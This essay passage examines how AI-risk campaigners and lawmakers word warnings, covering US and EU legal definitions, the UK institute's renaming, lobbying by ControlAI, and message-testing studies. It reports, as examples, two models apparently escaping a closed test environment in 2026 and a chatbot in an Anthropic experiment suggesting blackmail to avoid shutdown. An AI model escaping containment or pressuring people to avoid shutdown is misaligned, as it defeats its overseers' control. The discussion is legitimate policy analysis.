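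California's lawmakers also changed the threshold in SB 53 while keeping the same word. An earlier draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and a later analysis gives the present figure of 50. The station attack would not have met the earlier threshold unless it had injured at least 41 more people. New York changed both the word and the number. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 people. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the governor threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, and the sponsor compromised. New York's lawmakers therefore adopted the phrase "catastrophic risk" through bargaining over which state's law to copy, and there is no sign that anyone chose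 it for its effect on listeners.

These definitions affect public statements as well as incident reports. Both states forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company might break this rule by playing down the danger of a nerve-agent attack, but would not break it by playing down the danger of dosing errors. California also requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk".

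### Terms without a number

The EU's term, "systemic risk", is much looser. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread widely through products built on those models. A model that helped one attacker use a nerve agent could help others, so that risk would probably qualify even though a single attack might not spread in this way. The Act's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage, lists chemical weapons and loss of control alongside discriminatory content, and mentions chain reactions that could affect "an entire city".

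Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty instead of resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. This flexibility avoids an arbitrary threshold, such as one that treats 51 injuries as a catastrophe but not 50, and lets regulators respond to dangers that the drafters didn't foresee. However, a company may not know what it must prevent. The EU did not change this definition when it amended the Act in July 2026, as the text on EUR-Lex shows.

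The closest thing to "civilisational risk" in American law is in the 2022 Act. Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines an existential risk only as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A permanent world dictatorship, which Bostrom and Ord would class with extinction, is therefore not an existential risk under this law, though it might well be a setback to civilisation.

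A third term in the Act, "global catastrophic and existential threats", also covers anything that may cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure. Although the Act defines these terms, it does not distinguish them clearly. A long national power cut could be a global catastrophic threat without being a global catastrophic risk.

This vagueness does little harm because the Act regulates no one. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to consult a long list of departments and report to Congress every ten years. The reporting section calls for expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years. Officials can study a danger to civilisation without deciding exactly where it begins, although a company facing a fine would want a precise definition.

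The state laws keep much of the content of extinction warnings, but their findings don't mention the end of humanity. SB 53's findings list loss of control as a source of catastrophic risk, alongside hacking and biological attacks. In *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the New York State Senate likewise presented the RAISE Act to the public with a warning about "society losing control over general-purpose AI".

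### From safety to security

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which it had founded in 2023 to test advanced models, the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) explained that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office.

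The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change. But the renaming came with a new team and a list of excluded subjects, which changed the institute's emphasis. The new name also suited the politics of that week. Days earlier, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government did not cite American opinion as a reason, but four months later the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

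We can't know what effect the British institute's change of name had, because we can't compare it with what would have happened under the old name. Officials remained interested in the risk of losing control of AI. In July 2025 the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems in line with human intentions. That October the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library quotes this warning from a question put to ministers. Officials seem to have found "security" a respectable way to raise a worry that many people associate with films.

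### Blunter words in 2026

By autumn 2026, some politicians had stopped looking for a milder term. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than humans, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

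The bill has trouble defining superintelligence. Waiting until it exists would be too late, so the bill also bans systems with listed "precursor" traits. The earlier those traits appear, the more useful the ban is as a precaution, but the easier it is for critics to say that it covers ordinary products. In November, Casar called a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The term for this, "recursive self-improvement", is clumsier than "superintelligence", but it describes an activity that an inspector might be able to detect.

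Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, used different words in a speech on 30 November, which the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI and a plan for an international agreement. The phrase "humans must remain in control" describes something to preserve rather than a threat, so voters can support it without agreeing on how likely extinction is, and a committee can take responsibility for it. A binding law would still have to define control, which may be why Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British bill.

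Sanders and Burnham spoke after leading AI companies had themselves called for a slowdown, and at a time when the public was much more worried. They may have become blunter because the danger had become easier to talk about, so their statements do not prove that blunt language works.

### Candour in private meetings

Advocates disagree about how openly to discuss extinction with lawmakers. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that people who fear extinction, including those who work in policy, should say so plainly. In his view, lawmakers find the idea easier to take seriously when an advocate treats it as a sensible worry shared by eminent scientists than when the advocate sounds embarrassed by it.

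The British campaign group ControlAI has briefed lawmakers on the threat from AI on a large scale. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with members of all parties between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports twice as many meetings. ControlAI later said it had briefed over 150 parliamentarians about extinction and had over 100 supporters, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 lawmakers backed the campaign by July 2026.

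If nearly all of the 125 supporters came from those meetings, about two in three of the people briefed signed up. That is a high rate for a small group with a strange message, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because lawmakers who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation. The supporters make up roughly 7 per cent of the 1,700 or so members of the two houses and the three other legislatures. Members of the Lords also never face an election, so they can endorse an odd-sounding cause without defending it to voters.

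The language used in meetings with lawmakers also differs from the language of the commitment they sign. Andrea, in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, says the group informs lawmakers "without mincing words" about extinction, but describes the coalition as lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as "a national security threat". Fortune likewise describes a campaign for the government to recognise a threat to national and global security. Candour about extinction may have persuaded the lawmakers, with "security" giving them wording they could sign, or the security wording may have been mostly what persuaded them. The number of signatures is consistent with either explanation.

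Emails from the public seem to have added little. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers brought in between five and ten supporters. It attributes most recruitment to other methods, chiefly the briefings. Meetings differ from emails in many ways besides vocabulary, including the chance to ask questions.

Other advocates think that talking plainly about extinction reduces their credibility and their access to lawmakers. Lawmakers have little time, and an adviser who decides that a visitor is a "doomer" may not arrange a second meeting. This could also hurt the visitor's colleagues who want help with a modest bill on testing or reporting. These losses are hard to see because politicians rarely explain why they have written someone off. ControlAI's list of supporters shows that some people are receptive despite the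 talk of extinction, but not how many people it has alienated.

Avoiding talk of extinction also has risks. An advocate who fears extinction but talks only about fraud may get a law that covers only fraud, and a lawmaker who later learns of the real worry may feel deceived. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 American state legislators, treats rival definitions of the problem as one possible trigger for partisan division over AI. The risk of division applies to "security" and "fairness" as well as to "extinction".

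Both sides rely mainly on their own conversations, although experiments with lawmakers are possible. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. In a Niskanen Center interview, Zelizer described briefing about 75 of them in a Southern state, with material on 16 real bills. A campaign group could toss a coin before each meeting to decide whether to open with extinction or national security, then make the same request either way and record who signs and who agrees to meet again. Lawmakers talk to one another, so some assigned to one version would hear about the other.

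Sample size would be a bigger obstacle. If about half of lawmakers signed, a study of 200 meetings could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 percentage points or more between the two openings. Detecting a ten-point gap would take nearly 800 lawmakers, more than sit in the House of Commons.

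## Near harms, real incidents and specific remedies as alternatives

Americans find warnings about jobs and children more compelling than warnings about extinction, and they seem to find a catastrophe more plausible after hearing about something AI has already done. Neither finding comes from an experiment with a control group, so nobody knows how effective the better messages are. There is firmer evidence that most people support specific rules for AI, including penalties for large disasters.

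### Jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on six themes, with three messages on each, and existential risk did worst. On 20 and 21 October 2025, participants chose the messages that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while those about inequality and mental health did worse.

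Existential risk ranked last or second last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The claim in the paper's abstract that the theme was the weakest "across all demographics" is therefore overstated.

The researchers used best-worst scaling, also known as MaxDiff. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. That makes 15 × 4 = 60 showings, so each person saw each message about 60 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3 times. Across all 1,063 participants, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is:

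score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

For example, a message that people picked as the most compelling 1,200 times and the least compelling 500 times would score (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500 = 0.2.

This method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can give every serious-sounding message a high mark.

The drawback is that every question produces exactly one "most compelling" and one "least compelling". Across all 18 messages the two kinds of pick cancel out, so the average score is about zero however persuasive or useless the messages are. The scores can rank messages, but they cannot show whether any of them works better than silence. Two invented cases illustrate the problem:

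| Message | Effect on willingness to sign a petition, case A | Effect on willingness to sign a petition, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +6 points | −1 point |
| Weapons | +4 points | −3 points |
| Extinction | +2 points | −5 points |

If people judged the messages accurately, both cases would produce the same ranking. In case A, talking about extinction would still help a campaign, though less than talking about jobs. In case B, the campaign would do better to say nothing. Researchers could tell the cases apart by giving some people no message and then offering everyone a real petition.

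Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme. One message lowered the mental health average: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rose to about zero. A clumsy message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way.

The modest success of the messages about weapons suggests that people do not reject every warning of mass death. Weapons are familiar, and listeners can easily imagine someone using one. Trippenbach and colleagues think international tensions at the time may have raised these messages' scores.

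Jobs may also be less useful to campaigners than their first-place ranking suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Scores for messages about children varied least, so these messages are the safer choice for a campaigner who can't test every draft.

Trippenbach and a co-author work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The other two authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want strong rules against catastrophic risks, so they have no obvious motive to make warnings about extinction look bad. But they also argue in the paper for campaigning on near harms, and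 they designed both the messages and the test.

People's opinion of a message is only a rough guide to its effect. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, where 1 would be a perfect match. This may be partly because people who already agree with a message tend to think it is effective.

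Redesigning a message will probably bring campaigners only modest gains. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed existing meta-analyses and found that the better of two designs typically had an advantage equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, or 0.2 standard deviations. This is smaller than the average effect of a fear appeal. The design that does better on average can still do worse in a particular campaign. Changing what a message is about may have more effect than changing its design, but best-worst scaling cannot measure how much.

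Nearness may not fully explain which subjects do well either. *UK Compass*, a report on a December 2025 survey of UK adults, compared how likely people thought AI dangers were with how much those dangers worried them. Loss of privacy and the replacement of low-paid jobs scored high on both. Biological weapons and threats to children's safety worried people a great deal but seemed less likely. If Americans think similarly, messages about children may succeed because people care so much about the victims, even when the harm does not feel close.

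### Real incidents

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in late July and mid-August 2026. The groups consisted of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script, so researchers can see how they respond to each line.

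The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. This argument convinced liberals more than conservatives.

For the August groups, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a recent security incident in which two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment (Fortune, 2026). Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers July's groups had dismissed as fearmongering seemed plausible to these participants.

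The comparison offers only weak evidence. Focus groups are small, and Engagious does not report how many people took part. It also did not randomly assign people to the scripts, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade from the start. News about AI in the intervening weeks could also have affected their responses.

The firm also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because people who used AI didn't think this was happening to them, with the argument that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted in the new script that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make the danger seem like fantasy, whereas Engagious thinks they gave people a familiar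 reference point. Which of these happens may depend on whether there has been a real incident, because an incident gives people a reason to think that the film was partly right.

Search data give the idea some independent support. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, which hundreds of experts signed, and after the British summit later that year. The searches rose in August 2025, apparently in response to news of a teenager's suicide and a lawsuit over a chatbot's role in it. They indicate curiosity rather than support for a law, and the researchers warn that search patterns are volatile.

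An incident can also persuade people of more than it proves. A model that gets out of a test environment shows that containment can fail, but not that a later model would aim to kill everyone or be able to. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories because people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. That habit makes the stories effective, but it can also lead listeners to overestimate the danger.

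Campaigners may be tempted to make an incident sound worse than it was. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told an audience about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the video flopped until Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in the research paper. It then got 10 million views.

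This is the most dramatic effect of a single word in the evidence, but it comes from one video with no comparison, and YouTube might have started recommending it for other reasons. Views also measure only attention. "Murder" described a different part of the experiment from "blackmail", so Spartz changed the emphasis along with the label.

### Specific rules

Both rounds of focus groups also considered six policies:

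- The US Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies report worrying incidents.
- Companies keep a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States may pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centres.

Participants in the July groups supported these measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy, but they were more receptive to particular measures. Liberals liked the measures too, though some expected companies to ignore them or government to enforce them badly. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

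If this result holds more widely, campaigners may be able to win support for a rule without convincing people about extinction. But participants had just heard a script arguing for the rules, and they gave up nothing by agreeing.

A much larger survey found similar support. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans whether AI companies should face major fines or penalties in five situations. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws, but the questions describe near and distant harms in similar terms.

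| What the AI does | Voters who support major penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gives instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | 69% |
| Causes a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gives a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Support for the rule rises with the seriousness of the harm and does not depend on whether the harm has already happened or sounds like a film plot. Finding a rogue AI implausible therefore doesn't seem to make people reject the rule. However, a penalty applies only after the harm has occurred, so someone who thinks AI will never go rogue can support it without expecting anyone to be penalised. Persuading the same person to accept a costly precaution would be harder.

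Toscano and Stone also ran a voting experiment in which they randomly varied a candidate's party and AI policy, then asked people whether the policy would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. The researchers advise taking such reports "with a grain of salt", because people often predict their own votes badly. The experiment didn't include a candidate who promised to prevent a catastrophe.

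British evidence suggests that a rule works best as part of a longer argument. *UK Compass* tested five policy messages by having people rate them from 0 to 100 as they listened. The highest-scoring messages named someone responsible, described a tangible consequence and proposed a clear remedy. Messages that offered hope without a plan did well while people were listening but lost support on reflection, and they divided people by party. The hopeful article in Johanna's experiment may have avoided this problem because it described work already under way.

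Five messages are too few to separate the effect of this structure from the effect of the subjects. Naming someone responsible may matter a good deal, though. According to the report, reining in the power of technology billionaires was the only theme tested that appealed to both Green and Reform UK voters. Inequality did poorly in the American best-worst test, so the billionaire theme's success may depend on the country or on having someone to blame.

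### Making a danger feel closer

Campaigners can also try to reduce a danger's psychological distance, or how remote it feels in time, place, likelihood or relation to oneself. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that helps people write stories about how an unfamiliar event would affect their own lives. The program asks about a person's circumstances, writes an opening for the story, and suggests how to continue whenever the writer pauses.

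In the first of two experiments, people spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist caused by cuts to science funding. In the second, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Other participants read an expert's story on the same subject, or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on American parents. Some read a letter describing two possible climates in 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. The letter was written as if from either a stranger or the parent's own child, whose name and details it used. A control group read a factual report on the same two futures.

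| Experiment | People | Comparison | Danger felt closer | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own story about science funding | 1,007 | Expert's story | Yes, by 0.36 standard deviations | Up 0.16 standard deviations |
| Own story about satellites | 894 | Expert's story | Yes, by 0.38 standard deviations | Up 0.54 standard deviations |
| Letter about the climate | 1,654 | Factual report | No clear change | No detectable change |

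The personal stories made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but only the satellite story changed opinions much. The science funding story raised policy support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with writing about something unrelated, a difference that could easily be chance. Making a danger feel closer therefore does not reliably increase support for a policy.

Familiarity may be part of the explanation. Among people who knew little about the issue, the science funding story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert's story did, but it made hardly any difference among the rest. Few people have firm views on satellite security. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also replaced two policy questions with seven that were more sensitive between the experiments, so they may simply have measured opinion better the second time.

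The letters increased parents' empathy for people living in 2050 but barely changed their support for climate policies. On a seven-point scale, the letter from the child changed support by −0.05, with a margin of error from −0.25 to 0.14. Donations to a tree-planting charity rose by three or four percentage points, too little to rule out chance. Using the parent's own child instead of a stranger made no clear difference.

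These results conflict less than they seem to. The letters did not make climate change feel closer, so they did not test whether closeness changes opinions. Most American parents already have views on climate change, and reading a letter takes less effort than writing a story. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. A parent who feels more for future people but has less hope of helping them may be no more likely to support a policy.

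Powdthavee and colleagues also counted only people who opened both versions of the future. This left 659 in the control group but 515 and 480 in the groups that received letters. If less patient people dropped out of the letter groups, those who remained were not quite comparable with the control group.

Neither study dealt with extinction, which would be hard to personalise. Someone can write about a day without satellite navigation because they would survive it, but a story in which everyone dies leaves little daily life to describe. A writer would have to focus on the early stages, such as empty shops or a hospital without power, and readers might remember these instead of the extinction.

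### Whether support carries over

Winning support by talking about jobs or children may not produce rules that prevent a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that concern about everyday harms can lead to broad measures, such as safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which governments could then use against larger dangers. They compare this with how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a lasting agenda for "the environment".

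They admit that this may not happen. Politicians could respond to a chatbot scandal with an age limit and consider the matter closed. Whether a near worry helps depends on the rule it produces:

| Rule | Worry that could win support for it | Use against a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits on companion chatbots | Children | Almost none |
| Employers report layoffs caused by AI | Jobs | Almost none |
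| Companies pay for harm their AI causes | Children | Some, though no court could fine a company after extinction |
| Independent tests before release | Children, mental health | Considerable, if the tests look for loss of control and help with weapons |
| Companies report serious incidents | Privacy, security | Considerable, because regulators get early warning |

Job loss, the theme that ranked highest, may be the hardest to connect to existential risk, because retraining and reports of layoffs might help workers but would not make a powerful system safer. Messages about children fit safety testing better, although a test for harmful advice to teenagers would not necessarily show whether a model could evade human control.

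Some people support limits on harmful uses of AI but oppose limits on its development. The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) takes this position in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, where he opposes state laws that would restrict development. He takes the welfare of children seriously and could support a law on companion chatbots while opposing the rules that campaigners on extinction risk most want.

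The survey by Toscano and Stone is slightly encouraging, since about 70 per cent of voters supported penalties for harm to a teenager and about the same share supported penalties for a rogue AI. The two shares add up to 139 per cent, so at least 39 per cent of voters must have supported both, and the overlap could be nearly 70 per cent. But supporting both doesn't necessarily mean that support for one led to support for the other. To test for that effect, researchers would need to show some people a message about children and then ask everyone about a law against catastrophic risk.

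### Whether leaving out extinction is misleading

Near-harm campaigns also face an ethical objection. Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction for their honesty, but distrusts organisations that survey the public for "whatever messages will turn people against AI". On this view, someone who campaigns about children because the subject ranked highly in a test is using it as a tool.

Choosing among true reasons is not dishonest in itself. A doctor who worries about a patient's lungs may talk about the cost of cigarettes because the patient cares more about money. Both are real reasons to quit. But it would be dishonest for the doctor to say cigarettes were expensive without believing it, or for a campaigner to talk about lost jobs without expecting AI to replace many workers.

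But AI campaigners' different reasons often support different rules. A parent who thinks a campaign is about companion chatbots will reasonably see an age limit as a victory, while the campaigner sees it as a small step or a distraction. Leaving out the campaigner's other reasons has then misled the parent about the campaigner's aims, even if every sentence was true. This is less of a problem when the campaign is for a rule that serves both purposes, such as independent testing.

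Hiding the main reason is also risky because people can find out. Trippenbach and colleagues have published their strategy of using everyday harms to build support for rules against catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that AI safety groups pay for videos by popular creators, some of which leave out the most dire forecasts, and that the movement's newer allies don't necessarily share its fear of extinction. A lawmaker, or an ally who joined to protect workers, might feel used on learning the main reason.

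Campaigners can reply that one message can cover both near and far harms. Engagious recommends starting with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then describing a real incident, then future catastrophes, and finally the rules that would help. This order gives listeners a reason to take the speaker's main worry seriously before they hear it. The firm says it worked with men and women of both ideologies.

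The links between near-term harms and existential risk can be real as well as rhetorical. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of present AI can magnify other existential risks. For example, false information might make it harder for governments to cooperate during a nuclear crisis. On this argument, someone who worries about extinction has a direct reason to care about misinformation today.

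However, starting with near harms did not work by itself in the focus groups. Engagious had expected that addressing people's current concerns would make the script credible enough to introduce a catastrophe, but the July script still failed to convince conservatives. The account of a real incident seems to have made the difference. Engagious did not test the same material in another order, so listeners might have responded just as well if the incident had come first. A sequence also takes several minutes, so someone who leaves after the part about jobs will not hear about extinction, and a headline has room for only one step.

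### One sentence rewritten three ways

Suppose a campaigner writes, "Advanced AI poses an existential risk, so the government should regulate it." If the campaigner replaced "existential" with "civilisational", readers would learn nothing more about what might happen or what the government should do. The three versions below ask for the same specific rule but give different reasons for it.

A near-harm version could be "Companies offer chatbot companions to children as young as four, so the government should test AI systems before release." Toscano and Stone found such apps in an app store, so a sceptical reader can check the claim. The sentence also uses one of the two themes that Americans found most compelling. But it leaves out the campaigner's main reason, and an age limit instead of testing would satisfy many readers. The apps may not use the powerful systems that worry the campaigner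 most.

The incident version might read: "Two AI models reportedly escaped from a closed test in July 2026, so the government should test AI systems before release." This describes an event instead of a prediction, and the event supports the proposed rule more directly. The argument should also depend less on whether readers trust the heads of AI companies. However, it doesn't mention how bad an escape could be, so some readers may conclude that the company just needs better security. It will also lose force as the incident gets older, and sooner if investigators find that it was less serious than first reported.

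A candid version gives both the incident and the campaigner's fear: "Two AI models reportedly escaped from a closed test in July 2026, and a more capable one could kill everyone, so the government should test AI systems before release." It tells readers the campaigner's main reason in ordinary words, so nobody can later accuse the campaigner of hiding it. But it doesn't explain how an escape would lead to extinction, and people who find extinction far-fetched may reject the whole sentence, including the proposed testing rule. An editor short of space might also keep only "could kill everyone".
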